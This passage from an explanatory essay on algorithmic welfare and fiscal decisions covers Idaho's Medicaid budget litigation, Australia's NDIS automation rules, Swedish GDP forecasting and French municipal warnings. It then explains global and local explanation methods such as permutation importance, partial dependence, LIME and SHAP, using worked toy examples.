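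Idaho found it surprisingly hard to write an explanation of a personal budget. The software exported its results straight into a notice, with copies of the inventory and the budget calculation attached. Recipients could see this year's budget, but not why it was smaller than last year's.

An assessor might tick "total support" for toileting one year and "assistance" the next. The new sheet would show the amount for "assistance" and add up correctly. To find out what happened, the recipient would have to compare it line by line with last year's sheet, then guess what the assessor saw or heard that changed the answer. The guess matters most, because the recipient can't argue with the change without knowing the reason for it. The Ninth Circuit held that a notice must contain enough detail for people to prepare a defence, and that the notice before it did not.

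The district court found the same flaws in a second version of the notice. The third version came much closer to being acceptable. It included a box for the assessor to tick if the person's answers had changed and another to tick if the assessor had "observed or verified" the change. The court thought the notice would be good enough if, for example, an assessor watched a man dress himself more easily than before, ticked both boxes and wrote down what they had seen. But assessors often relied on documents or on what other people told them. An assessor could then tick the "observed or verified" box and write nothing, and the man would not know why the assessor believed he could dress more easily. The court rejected this version and suggested a separate box for verified changes, with a compulsory explanation next to it.

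The court wanted an explanation of the change in the inputs, not of the formula, and only the assessor could give it. The court also suggested a space for reductions unrelated to the person's answers, though it only assumed that these could happen. They could in principle. If a state lowers the amount it attaches to "total support", a person who gives identical answers in both years gets less money, and comparing the two inventories would not show why.

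### Where the amounts came from

K.C. could check that the software had added $8,881.87 for her living situation, but she could not tell from the sheet why it had added that amount.

The state had derived its amounts from records for 2009 and 2010. It started with 3,512 records and threw out about 1,300 because they were clearly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that didn't match any in the state's systems. Many of the rest were incomplete or unbelievable, including one that gave a participant a budget of $24 million. Staff eventually loaded 998 records into their statistical software, which could use only 733. Nobody found out why at the time, but a later analysis showed that the other records lacked crucial assessment data.

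The court put the loss at 66 per cent of the original sample. The state started with 3,512 records, had 2,212 after the first discard, and ended with 733. The court's figure roughly matches the drop from 2,212, but the loss from the full 3,512 was 79 per cent.

Idaho replied that the final sample was still statistically significant. Its 733 records were not a small number for a formula of this kind, but the missing records were not a random selection. The region around the city of Caldwell was substantially underrepresented because of a change in how it kept its database, and there may have been other gaps that nobody looked for. The court concluded that so many known errors were a sign of unknown ones and of poor quality control.

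An Idaho programme manager thought the tool set a budget that might be too low for about 15 per cent of participants, and the state's principal research analyst put the figure at up to 10 per cent. In a programme of around 3,600 people, that is about 540 people by the manager's estimate and up to 360 by the analyst's. Idaho pointed out that the average participant used less than their authorised budget, but that is weak evidence that budgets were adequate for the people with the greatest needs.

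The state knew it was supposed to recalculate the tool every year but had not done so. It had also never checked how many people received too little. The programme manager testified that the state had planned to test the tool regularly, but that lawyers had advised it to stop any testing or improvement while the lawsuit continued.

Before 2016, Idaho had also abolished a process in which a person reconsidered the tool's figure. Reviewers had increased 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered, which suggests that they often saw something the formula had missed. That share isn't the tool's error rate, though, because the people who asked for reconsideration were presumably those with the most to complain about.

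### An appeal without reasons

The only remaining option was to appeal, starting with an informal review by one of two programme managers. They could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Idaho's legislature had imposed this test in 2011, but neither it nor the department had defined it, so the manager used her own judgement. If she refused, the person learned only the outcome, which made the human review much more opaque than the software.

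The appeal process was also hard to use. As of March 2015, 859 participants had no legal guardian and did not live with a close relative. A service coordinator testified that none of her clients could manage an appeal alone and that most could not read the notice. The coordinators received no pay specifically for work on appeals. When asked how the state made sure that people with nobody to help them could appeal, the manager said she was not aware that the state did anything.

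Part of each budget depended on scores from the Scales of Independent Behavior, a commercial test booklet of about 20 pages. The assessor scored tasks such as copying a circle, added up the points and transferred them by hand to worksheets. The court noted that a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the questions and answers but not copy them, and hearing officers refused to let them use the booklet as evidence, because the publisher feared losing sales and thought people would rehearse the answers.

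The court weighed these interests with a standard American test, which compares what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government. It sided with the participants because they could hardly prove that an assessor had added up the scores wrongly if they could not show the scores at the hearing. The publisher's concerns were real, but the state could meet them by showing only the relevant pages and asking for an order to keep them confidential. The EU's highest court later struck a similar balance on trade secrets.

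The US District Court for the District of Idaho also held that the tool's unreliability itself violated due process, because it deprived people of their property arbitrarily. Even a clear explanation in the notice would not have saved the formula, because the state could not show that the amounts it set were soundly related to people's needs. But the court did not say how much Idaho had to spend. It dismissed a claim that budget limits discriminated against people with developmental disabilities, remarking that every state entitlement has such limits, and did not decide whether cuts would push particular claimants into institutions.

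The court gave the state 90 days to produce four plans for giving access to the booklet, providing a committed and competent helper for every appeal, defining "health and safety", and improving and regularly testing the tool. It also preliminarily approved a partial settlement that would let anyone inspect and copy the state's budget methods.

### Ten years of repairs

In a wider settlement later in 2016, Idaho agreed to develop a new system with input from participants and their families. One candidate for the new assessment was the Supports Intensity Scale, which 20 states and the District of Columbia used. Its publisher does not allow Medicaid recipients to see the manual that explains how it works, and Idaho asked the court for permission to enforce that ban. A magistrate judge refused in 2023. The ACLU of Idaho reports that she found that keeping the manual from people throughout the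 process, especially during appeals, "defies logic". Idaho could release the manual or choose another assessment.

The state had lost the dispute over the old product and was now asking to do almost exactly the same thing with a new one. Part of the reason may be commercial. States buy these assessments ready-made, and if every publisher insists on secrecy, a state that wants an open assessment has few options.

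In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who works with the parties on the court's behalf, to speed things up. By late November 2025, almost fourteen years after the claimants filed the case, Idaho had still not put a fair new system in place, according to the ACLU. The claimants won nearly every round, and anyone could check the formula by hand, but they still needed years of sworn testimony, experts on both sides and $400,234 in interim legal fees to find out where the formula's numbers came from.

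### Home care in Australia

Australia's home care algorithm has the same basic design as Idaho's tool. Assessors cannot change its result, so anyone who disagrees has to ask for a review.

Brennan and colleagues counted 834 requests for review and report that demand for advocacy services has risen by 50 per cent since the assessment tool was introduced. Like Idaho's 62 per cent, these figures come from people who were unhappy enough to seek help. They show that many people disagree with the tool's results, but working out how often it is wrong would require the total number of assessments and the results of the reviews. A bill in the Senate would let assessors override the tool, as the Ombudsman wants.

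Overrides are an easy way to test a formula if each assessor has to write down a reason and the department counts the reasons. If a hundred assessors raised the level for people with the same neurological illness, that would suggest that the questionnaire handles the illness badly. Overrides could also bring back the inconsistency that the algorithm was supposed to remove, with generous assessors in one town and strict ones in the next. Banning them would make the results look consistent, but the department would lose this evidence of problems with the formula.

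### What the Australian disability law allows

The bill that Brennan and colleagues criticised in May 2026 became law on 20 August. Its rules on automation took effect seven days after it was signed, according to People with Disability Australia's *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next*. These rules are more careful than the early criticism suggests, but they have some large gaps.

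The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the chief executive of the National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the scheme, may arrange for a computer program to act under certain sections of the law. The sections named so far mostly concern claims and payments, of which the agency handles more than 660,000 a day. One other section covers how supports are grouped in existing plans.

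The law keeps the most controversial part of the bill, which lets a computer program exercise judgement. But the chief executive must first publish an instrument that turns the judgement into fixed rules. The rules list circumstances, any one of which always leads to a yes or always leads to a no. The program must be able to establish each circumstance objectively, and a person must decide any case that fits none of them. The department's example is a claim for equipment that costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the claimant's plan.

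In effect, the law lets only a readable rule replace a human judgement, which is roughly what Rudin would want. A model made of several hundred decision trees seems unlikely to qualify. Brennan and colleagues would still object, because a judgement that always gives the same answer to the same listed facts is no longer a judgement. They would generally allow a program to exercise discretion only where this clearly benefits the person. The law permits the department's example, which would pass that test, but it also permits a rule that always answers no, which would fail.

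Parliament made few changes to this part of the bill. In July the House of Representatives added an independent review of the whole law in 2029 and a requirement to publish certain arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The Senate's changes, listed in the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), do not mention automation.

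Some of the remaining safeguards are weaker than they look. If a program makes a wrong decision, the chief executive can substitute a better one but cannot delegate this power. Formally, then, one person corrects the mistakes of a system that handles hundreds of thousands of claims a day. Brennan and colleagues had asked Parliament to let other officers make these corrections. People keep any review rights they would have had if a human had decided, but the law creates no new ones.

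When the agency notifies someone of an automated decision, it must say that a computer program made it. The decision stands even if the agency fails to do this. It also stands if the chief executive fails to take reasonable steps to ensure the program acts lawfully, although a court can still find an individual decision invalid for other reasons. The department argues that any other rule would put thousands of routine payments in doubt every day, which is a fair argument for payments but a much weaker one for cuts. In Idaho, the budgets did not change because the notices were defective, which gave the state a strong reason to improve the notices.

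### Who will set the new budgets

From April 2027, the agency will begin moving people to a new kind of plan. A trained assessor will interview each person using a questionnaire called I-CAN, which covers 12 areas of life such as mobility and personal care. The law then requires the agency to calculate the person's total budget using a method set out in rules.

The sections on these budgets are not among those open to automation. The department says it left them out because the planning process needed more work. The minister can add them later through an instrument that Parliament may reject. For now, the NDIS says people will keep making decisions that need judgement, including decisions on plans.

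The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing reads the law as generally requiring no authorising instrument for a program that only assists a human decision-maker, by doing calculations or recommending an outcome. It expects the new planning to involve at least this kind of assistance. A program could therefore calculate every budget in the scheme and an official could approve each one, without the agency publishing any fixed rules or telling anyone that a computer was involved. Whether the official had any real say would depend on whether the budget method allowed departures from the calculated result, and the NDIS was still planning to consult on updated rules in December 2026.

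The agency's defence is mainly about fairness. At present a person's budget can depend on which planner they get and how many specialist reports they can afford. The NDIS argues that a structured assessment will make budgets more consistent, reduce the need for expensive reports and give staff more time with participants. People will be able to ask for an internal review and then go to the independent Administrative Review Tribunal, which can reconsider the decision. The existing system's record is not a strong argument for keeping it. Information Age reports that during one period in 2024 the tribunal overturned 70 per cent of the scheme's decisions brought to it. That figure probably overstates how bad ordinary decisions were, because it covers only cases that people cared enough to take to a tribunal, but these were the kind of decisions that critics want to protect.

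Consistency is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the amounts are right. Idaho's tool gave people with the same answers the same budget, yet the budgets were too low for hundreds of people. The critics' better questions are about how the Australian amounts will be set. Georgia Van Toorn, a university lecturer, pointed out to Information Age in 2025 that the material released about I-CAN showed what the assessor would score but not how the scores would determine anyone's budget.

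NDIA's *Assessments and Budgeting co-design working group meeting December 2025* (2025) records that people with disabilities and their organisations asked whether the scale could measure needs that come and go, who would combine the parts of the assessment into a score, and how anyone would validate it independently. The presentation they heard described the tool as "not a computer algorithm". That is accurate for the interview, but Idaho's inventory wasn't an algorithm either until the software attached a price to each box.

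Budgets are also falling for reasons an assessment would not explain. Since October 2026, the NDIS has been reducing funding for social and community participation and for daily living skills as it reassesses people's plans. From February 2027, plans that are due to end will renew automatically with any of these reductions included. A participant could receive a smaller budget even if their needs have not changed, which is the situation the Idaho court's extra space on the notice was meant for.

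Parliament amended Australia's Privacy Act in 2024 to add a further duty, which takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the act, including federal agencies, will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions their computer programs make using personal information, if the decisions could significantly affect people. The duty also covers programs that do something substantially and directly related to such a decision, so it should apply to a budget calculation that an official then approves. This closes part of the gap left by the disability law. But a privacy policy need only describe the kinds of decisions and personal information involved, not the amount attached to each answer, which people in Idaho have had a right to inspect and copy since their settlement.

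## Global explanations of spending models

Australia's new privacy policies will describe automated decisions without referring to any one person. A global explanation is also general but much more detailed. Idaho's list of dollar amounts was a complete global explanation because the list was the model. When nobody can read a model directly, analysts have to work out its general behaviour by experiment.

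An example small enough to check by hand shows what these experiments find and what they miss. Suppose an agency predicts the yearly cost of supporting a disabled person at home from two facts. N is 1 if the person needs support at night and 0 if not, and R is 1 if the home is remote and 0 if not. The predicted cost, in thousands of euros, is

f(N, R) = 10 + 8N + 4R + 6NR.

The last term counts only for people with both needs, perhaps because a night worker can't get home from a remote village and has to be paid to stay. Half of the people need night support, half live remotely, and the two facts are unrelated, so there are four groups of equal size:

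| | Home in town | Remote home |
|---|---|---|
| No night support | €10,000 | €14,000 |
| Night support | €18,000 | €28,000 |

This model is a good test of explanation methods because anyone can read its formula. An analyst can apply each method as if the formula were unknown, then compare the result with it.

### Which inputs matter

An auditor who wants to know what a model depends on might start with *permutation importance*, which the statistician Leo Breiman proposed in 2001. The analyst takes records with known outcomes and measures the model's average error. Then she shuffles one column, so that each person gets somebody else's value, and measures the error again:

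importance of an input = error after shuffling it − error before.

Suppose the example's predictions match the recorded costs exactly, so the error before shuffling is zero. Shuffling N gives about half the people the wrong value. A wrong value moves the prediction by €8,000 for someone in town and by €14,000 for someone in a remote home, or €11,000 on average. Since half the people have a wrong value, the average error is €5,500. The same steps for R give €3,500.

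Night support matters more than remoteness, but how much more depends on the measure of error. Many analysts square the errors, which gives large ones extra weight. The scores (in thousands of euros, squared) are then 65 for night support and 29 for remoteness, so night support looks more than twice as important instead of about one and a half times.

A ranking like this can help determine whether a decision was authorised. If the act doesn't allow the agency to consider where people live, an importance of €3,500 for R is a serious finding. But the ranking doesn't show whether a remote home raises or lowers the prediction. It also requires known outcomes, which for personal budgets usually means past spending.

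### How the prediction changes

Legislators are more likely to ask how much extra the model allows for a remote home. *Partial dependence* answers this by giving everyone the same value for one input, leaving their other inputs alone, and averaging the predictions. For n people and a chosen value v,

PD(v) = (1/n) × the sum over all n people of f(v, the person's other inputs).

If the analyst sets N to 0 for everyone, half of the predictions are 10 and half are 14, so the average is 12. With N at 1, half are 18 and half are 28, so the average is 23. Partial dependence therefore rises by €11,000 for night support. For a remote home, it rises from 14 to 21, which is €7,000. These figures are useful in a policy debate because a legislator can ask whether €7,000 is a sensible allowance for living in a village.

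However, €7,000 is an average. The model adds €4,000 for a remote home if the person doesn't need night support and €10,000 if they do. If the legislature turned the average into a flat rural supplement, it would pay the first group €3,000 too much and the second group, who have the greatest needs, €3,000 too little.

Averaging can also hide opposing effects. If remoteness raised the prediction by €5,000 for half of the people and lowered it by €5,000 for the rest, partial dependence would be flat and remoteness would look irrelevant. Permutation importance would still detect its influence, because shuffling remoteness would make the predictions less accurate for both halves.

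One remedy is to plot a separate line for each person instead of one average line. Statisticians call this an individual conditional expectation plot. In the example, the plot for R would show one line from 10 to 14 and another from 18 to 28, and the different slopes would reveal the problem. With forty inputs and thousands of people, there are too many lines to read, so someone has to decide which groups to separate, and any group they don't think of stays hidden in the average.

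### When inputs move together

In the example, needs and homes are unrelated, which is rare in real records. Suppose people who need night support tend to move closer to town. The agency replaces R with the distance from town, d, measured in tens of kilometres from 0 to 4, and the model becomes

f(N, d) = 10 + 8N + d + 1.5Nd.

At 40 kilometres, this gives the same costs as a remote home did before. People are spread evenly over the 40 kilometres, but everyone who needs night support lives within 20. They make up half of the residents there, so they are a quarter of the whole population.

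To calculate partial dependence for distance, the analyst assigns every distance to every person. This includes assigning 40 kilometres to people who need night support, although none of them live at that distance. The result is a straight line that rises by €1,375 for every ten kilometres (1 + 1.5 × 0.25, in thousands).

*Accumulated local effects* leave out these imaginary people. The analyst cuts the distance into intervals and considers only the people who actually live in each one. She calculates each person's predicted cost at the near edge and at the far edge, averages the differences, and adds up the averages from one interval to the next:

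ALE(v) = the sum, over the intervals up to v, of the average of [f(far edge, other inputs) − f(near edge, other inputs)].

Software usually shifts the whole curve to average zero, which doesn't change its shape. Within 20 kilometres, the curve rises by €1,750 for every ten kilometres, because half of the residents need night support. Beyond 20 kilometres, it rises by €1,000 for every ten. The total rise is €5,500 with both methods. But a legislator who saw only partial dependence would think that the model adds €1,375 for each extra ten kilometres in the outer villages, when it adds €1,000 for every resident there.

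Accumulated local effects are a real improvement, but they are still averages. The €1,750 averages €1,000 for some residents and €2,500 for others. The curve also shows only what the model predicts, not whether more spending in a village would do any good.

Related inputs cause another problem, which accumulated local effects do not solve. Suppose the agency also records whether a home is off the bus network, and in its data these are exactly the remote homes. One model adds €7,000 for a remote home, a second adds €7,000 for being off the bus network, and a third adds €3,500 for each. Each person gets the same budget from all three models, but permutation importance assigns remoteness all of the importance in the first model, none in the second and a share in the third. With squared errors, the two inputs in the third model score about 6 each, so their total is only about half the 24.5 scored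 by the single input in the first. Retraining the model on next year's records could shift importance from one input to the other without changing anyone's budget.

An auditor should therefore be careful with a low score. An agency could show that "remote home" has no importance in its model while the bus column has the same effect on the predictions. Shuffling the two columns together would reveal this, since the error would then rise by €3,500 in all three models. But the auditor would first have to suspect that the columns are related.

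### A simpler copy

Citizens might prefer a short formula to a set of curves. A *global surrogate* is a readable model that imitates the original. The analyst runs the original model on a set of records and fits a simple model to its predictions, ignoring the actual costs. She then measures how closely the two agree:

R² = 1 − (average squared gap between the two models) ÷ (variance of the original's predictions).

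The best surrogate for the example that simply adds an amount for each need is 8.5 + 11N + 7R.

| Person | Original model | Surrogate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither need | €10,000 | €8,500 | −€1,500 |
| Night support only | €18,000 | €19,500 | +€1,500 |
| Remote home only | €14,000 | €15,500 | +€1,500 |
| Both | €28,000 | €26,500 | −€1,500 |

The average squared gap is 2.25 and the variance is 44.75, so R² is about 0.95. The agency could truthfully say that a simple formula explains 95 per cent of the variation in its model's predictions, even though every letter would be wrong by €1,500 if the agency used that formula in its letters.

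The 95 per cent also depends on who is in the data. If nobody in the data had both needs, the surrogate 10 + 8N + 4R would match the original perfectly. But when the first person with both needs applied, the surrogate would give her €22,000 and the original would give her €28,000.

Adding the NR term here would make the surrogate match the original model exactly. But then, as Cynthia Rudin argued, the agency would have no reason to keep the original. An imperfect surrogate can still give legislators a rough idea of the policy in a model, and auditors could use it to pull the files where the two models disagree most. But any global explanation, however faithful, is a poor source of reasons for an individual. If an assessor wrongly recorded a woman's home as being in town, the model's rankings and curves would look the same as if her record were right.

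### Sweden's explained forecasts

Global explanations seem to suit forecasts better than personal budgets, because a forecast is not an award to an individual. Governments use forecasts of gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy, to estimate tax revenue. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund found in 2018 that machine learning could produce more accurate GDP forecasts than the fund's own, but the best performer was a combination of models that nobody could interpret. The OECD describes such forecasts as improving accuracy but reducing fiscal transparency.

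The Swedish National Financial Management Authority tried to get the accuracy without losing the transparency. With a computer scientist from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, its staff trained a model on 68 economic series covering 104 quarters, from 1993 to 2018, and on recent values of GDP itself. Boström, Höglund and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Multivariate Time Series Forecasts*, measured how much each series affected a forecast by swapping in its past values one at a time:

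effect = the forecast − the average forecast with past values swapped in.

They then averaged the size of these effects over all the forecasts to get a global ranking.

The ranking of inputs depended heavily on choices that a minister would probably regard as technical. When the model predicted the level of GDP a year ahead, two past values of GDP were among the five most influential inputs. When it predicted the percentage change instead, eight other series ranked above every past value of GDP. The two versions were about equally accurate, with typical errors of 36 and 33 billion kronor. A minister could therefore tell parliament that the forecast relies on past GDP, or that it responds more to series such as exchange rates and interest rates, and either statement would accurately describe one of the models.

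The choice of past values also affected the results. Exports had a visible effect on the 2014 forecasts when Boström and colleagues swapped in values from the whole period, but not when they used only the latest 12 quarters. Both results are correct, because they compare 2014 with different times. Changing one series at a time can also combine, say, an interest rate from the 1990s with the exchange rate of 2014. The model is then forecasting for an economy that never existed, like the imaginary residents 40 kilometres from town.

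A more basic difficulty was that forecasters retrain the model whenever a new quarter's figures arrive, so each version is used for only one forecast and a general description of it soon stops being useful. For this reason, Boström and colleagues were more interested in explaining individual forecasts. They proposed a chart that arranges the swapped-in values by date, so that an official can see whether an input matters only in comparison with conditions long ago. They also pointed out that permutation importance cannot be used when a forecast is made, because nobody knows the outcome yet.

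The authority turned this work into a public web application that lets anyone produce a GDP forecast and see what influenced it. The authority wrote in a November 2023 entry for OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public sector innovation, that its machine-learning models beat its own forecasts from before the pandemic, but it gave no figures. It named accountability as its main challenge, since someone has to answer for a wrong forecast. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* presents the application more optimistically, as a way to use AI in forecasting "while ensuring accountability and trust". The authority's view is more convincing, because a chart can show that the exchange rate pushed a forecast up, but not who is responsible if the government then spends money it never receives. According to Riksarkivet, the Swedish national archives, the authority merged with another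 agency, Statskontoret, in January 2026 and no longer exists under its old name.

Parliament would also need to know whether the forecasts are accurate, which an explanation can't show. In *AI-based forecasting in Sweden*, Den Reijer, Stockhammar and colleagues (2025) at Sweden's central bank tested random forests and neural networks on GDP and inflation, using 120 economic and financial variables. They compared the results with simple benchmarks such as a random walk, which takes the latest value as the forecast. *Forecasting quarterly GDP growth rates*, a Swedish working paper, likewise compares a wide range of machine-learning models with linear ones. A finance ministry has little reason to use a complex model that can't beat benchmarks like these, even if the ministry can explain the model well.

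### French towns on a warning list

France's warning system for municipalities is closer to an individual decision, because it singles out particular towns. The tax authority, the DGFiP, uses it to find municipalities in financial difficulty, advise them and help them recover. At first, an algorithm scored each municipality on its past tax and financial data. The DGFiP later built a model that learned from four years of data to predict the fifth and also groups municipalities with similar finances.

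In 2022 the DGFiP tried the new model on 2,500 municipalities. The OECD reports that the model identified about 40 per cent of them (roughly 1,000) as in difficulty, and that the old algorithm had not identified around 17 per cent of these (about 170). It is unclear whether those 170 were early warnings or false alarms, because the OECD does not report how many later ran into trouble or how many struggling towns the new model missed.

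Suppose the DGFiP published a full set of global explanations and the mayor of one of those 170 towns read them. Permutation importance might show that debt matters more than any other input across the 2,500 municipalities, but her town might be on the list for a different reason. Partial dependence or accumulated local effects might show that the predicted risk climbs steeply above a certain level of debt. That would be more useful, since she knows her town's debt. But the curve is an average, and the model may treat her town's debt quite differently if the town borrowed to build a water plant that neighbouring towns pay to use. With a surrogate, she could enter her town's figures and get an answer, but she would not know whether her town was one where the surrogate and the model disagree.

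The older part of the system is easier to explain. *Amendement n° II-3066* (Berger, Gouffier Valente and colleagues, 2024), a proposal by French members of parliament, gives four main criteria for the government's alert network on local finances: how far a town can finance itself, how much of its spending is hard to cut, how much it owes, and how heavily it already uses its power to tax. A mayor could calculate all four. But the OECD does not say which inputs the new model uses, so a town that the old algorithm passed might find nothing wrong with its four ratios and still be on the new model's list.

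A study on the French government's site collectivites-locales.gouv.fr describes towns' finances rather than a model's predictions about them. It uses statistical models to estimate how much each factor, such as population, rurality or tourism, accounts for the differences between municipalities when the other factors are held constant. The mayor of a mountain resort could use it to argue that her town's finances are unusual for reasons outside her control, but it would not explain why the DGFiP's model had picked out her town.

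France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, has asked for better explanations in general. In *L'intelligence artificielle dans les politiques publiques* (2024), the court counted 35 AI systems at the finance ministry at the end of 2023, 13 of them in use. It suggested a ministry charter setting minimum standards for explaining decisions made with AI, and it designed its own method for checking whether systems meet such standards. However, none of its five formal recommendations mentions explanation. The first asks the ministry to decide who should steer its use of AI, and the court expected whoever was chosen to define the criteria.

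For now a flag brings a town advice, so a vague explanation may do little harm, but that would change if money depended on the flag. The 2025 budget bill asked some local authorities to contribute to repairing the public finances, and Berger and colleagues proposed to exempt any that were on the alert network or had been in the previous three years. They described the network as internal to the administration, and another amendment in the Assemblée nationale sought to give it a basis in law, since it rested on a government circular from 2001. Under such an exemption, towns that narrowly missed the list would have the strongest complaint. They would want to know why a neighbour with similar finances was included and they were not, which they could not learn from a ranking of inputs across 2,500 municipalities.

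## Local explanations of single awards

Local explanations describe a single case, which is usually what a mayor or a recipient wants to know about. One main form is the counterfactual explanation, such as "One more point for mobility would have raised your allowance." The other is the feature attribution, which divides a model's output into amounts and credits each amount to one input.

The home-support model from the previous section can serve as a test for both. It predicts a yearly cost, in thousands of euros, of 10 + 8N + 4R + 6NR, where N stands for a need for night support and R for a remote home. Suppose a woman needs night support and lives in a remote home, and the agency pays her the predicted €28,000. Anyone can read this formula, so the agency could list its parts: €10,000 for everyone, €8,000 for night support, €4,000 for the remote home and €6,000 for the combination. Attribution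 methods are for models whose parts can't be listed like this. They usually don't list combinations separately, so they have to divide the €6,000 between night support and the remote home, and there is no single right way to do that.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It resembles a global surrogate, except that the simple copy only has to match the model near one person. The analyst makes altered copies of the woman's record by switching off some of her facts at random, and runs the model on each copy. She gives every copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real record:

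weight = exp(−distance² ÷ width²).

Then she fits a short formula that adds an amount for each fact, choosing the amounts that make this total as small as possible:

the sum, over all copies, of weight × (the model's prediction − the formula's prediction)².

She also limits how many facts the formula may use, so that people can read it. The fitted amounts are the explanation.

With two facts there are only four possible records, so the analyst can use them all. Suppose the real record has a weight of 1, the two records with one need removed have a weight of ½ each, and the record with neither need has a weight of ¼. The best formula is then about 7.3 + 12N + 8R, so LIME attributes €12,000 to night support and €8,000 to the remote home. These amounts depend on the width, and nothing in the model determines which width is right. With a very large width, all four records count equally and the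 amounts are €11,000 and €7,000, as in the global surrogate. With a very small width, they approach €14,000 and €10,000, which is how much the prediction would fall if the woman lost one need and kept the other.

LIME is good at exposing models that rely on irrelevant details. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a model that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that the model was relying on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. A budget model could also rely on which version of the assessment form somebody used, and a few local explanations might reveal this.

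LIME has two limits when used for letters to recipients. If the model bends sharply even near the woman's record, no simple formula will match it there, though the analyst can measure and report the mismatch. And because LIME alters the copies at random, a second run can produce different amounts. In tests on models that used people's ages, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs than its main rival, SHAP. An agency that reran LIME for an appeal might have to explain why its reasons had changed even though the record and the model were the same.

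### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley developed the rule in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings when its members contribute more together than apart. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the team and divides among them the difference between the prediction for one person and the average prediction.

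The analyst starts from the average, €17,500, as if she knew nothing about the woman. She then reveals one fact at a time and notes how far the average prediction moves. The order matters, so she tries every order and takes the mean (all amounts in thousands of euros):

| Order | Night support adds | Remote home adds |
|---|---|---|
| Night support first | 23 − 17.5 = 5.5 | 28 − 23 = 5 |
| Remote home first | 28 − 21 = 7 | 21 − 17.5 = 3.5 |
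| Mean | 6.25 | 4.25 |

Night support therefore gets credit for €6,250 and the remote home for €4,250. Together they make up the €10,500 between the average and her €28,000. For M inputs, the general formula is

credit for input i = the sum, over every set S of the other inputs, of [s! × (M − s − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)].

Here s is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when the analyst knows only those inputs. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Forty inputs have more than a trillion such sets, so software uses a sample of them. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a formula as LIME does, but uses weights that Lundberg and Lee derived to make the fitted amounts Shapley values.

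Shapley's rule is appealing because it is the only rule with all four properties that Merrick and Taly (2019) list in *The Explanation Game*. The credits add up to the whole difference. Two inputs that always contribute equally get equal credit. An input that never contributes gets none. If a budget is the sum of two models' outputs, say one for care and one for transport, each input's credit is the sum of its credits in the two models.

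These are sensible properties for dividing a total among inputs, but they have no bearing on whether the total is fair to the woman. They also apply only once someone has defined v(S), and the choice of definition matters a great deal.

### Whom the recipient is compared with

The €17,500 that SHAP started from is its *baseline*, the reference case or population against which a feature attribution is measured. It isn't anybody's predicted cost, and an analyst could start from a particular person instead. She would then fill in the facts she has not yet revealed from that person's record:

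| Compared with | Their cost | Night support | Remote home |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of everyone | €17,500 | €6,250 | €4,250 |
| A person with neither need | €10,000 | €11,000 | €7,000 |
| A remote person without night support | €14,000 | €14,000 | €0 |
| A person in town with night support | €18,000 | €0 | €10,000 |

The model and the woman's €28,000 award are the same in every row. All four divisions are correct Shapley values, but they use different baselines, and the choice of baseline determines whom she is compared with. One division assigns nothing to her remote home, while another assigns everything to it.

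Merrick and Taly proved that the credits against a whole population are the average of the credits against each of its members, and this holds here. Her own group is a quarter of the population, and comparing her with someone identical gives zero for both needs. The average for night support is (11 + 14 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4, or 6.25.

Like any average, it can hide large individual effects. Merrick and Taly explained one prediction of hourly bike rentals and found that the hour of the day got a tiny average credit, even though it was the most influential input in over 60 per cent of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others, and these effects nearly cancelled out.

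They recommend choosing the comparison to suit the question. In a model of loan defaults, they looked at a rejected applicant with a high income. Compared with all applications, none of the applicant's high risk score was attributed to income or credit score. Compared with accepted applications only, some of it was attributed to both, and some to the applicant's debts. A rejected applicant presumably wants to know how they differ from people who got a loan, so the second comparison is more useful to them.

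For personal budgets, the best baseline is often the recipient's own record from last year. If the woman already lived in her remote home and has only now started to need help at night, her budget has doubled from €14,000 to €28,000, and night support accounts for the whole increase. This comparison works only if the agency used the same model in both years. Idaho's original notices lacked a comparison like this.

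An agency could also pick a baseline that suits it. If villagers complained that it ignored the cost of living far from town, it could compare them with people in town and show remoteness adding €10,000. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables of data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that replacing missing facts with zeros, means or medians can fundamentally shift the attribution. An agency should therefore state the comparison in the letter, for example "compared with a person who lives in town and needs the same support".

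Related inputs cause a further problem because the explanation depends on how unknown facts are filled in. In the earlier example of the bus network, one model adds €7,000 for a remote home and ignores the matching bus column. Living in a remote home puts a person €3,500 above that model's average. Kernel SHAP fills in unknown facts from other people's records, regardless of what the analyst already knows, and attributes all €3,500 to the remote home. SHAP's original definition instead uses the known facts to guess the unknown ones. Learning that a home is off the bus network then reveals that it is remote, so each column gets €1,750. A recipient given this second explanation might dispute the bus column, even though it had no effect on the model's result.

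The same thing can hide discrimination. Merrick and Taly built a toy model that recommends hiring every man and no woman for a removals firm. For a man who was good at lifting, SHAP's original definition gave his lifting ability as much credit as his sex, although the model did not use lifting ability. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) concludes that these variants give such different results that the claim of a unique method becomes meaningless. It proposes a version with one explicit baseline and its own proof of uniqueness, but the analyst still has to choose the baseline.

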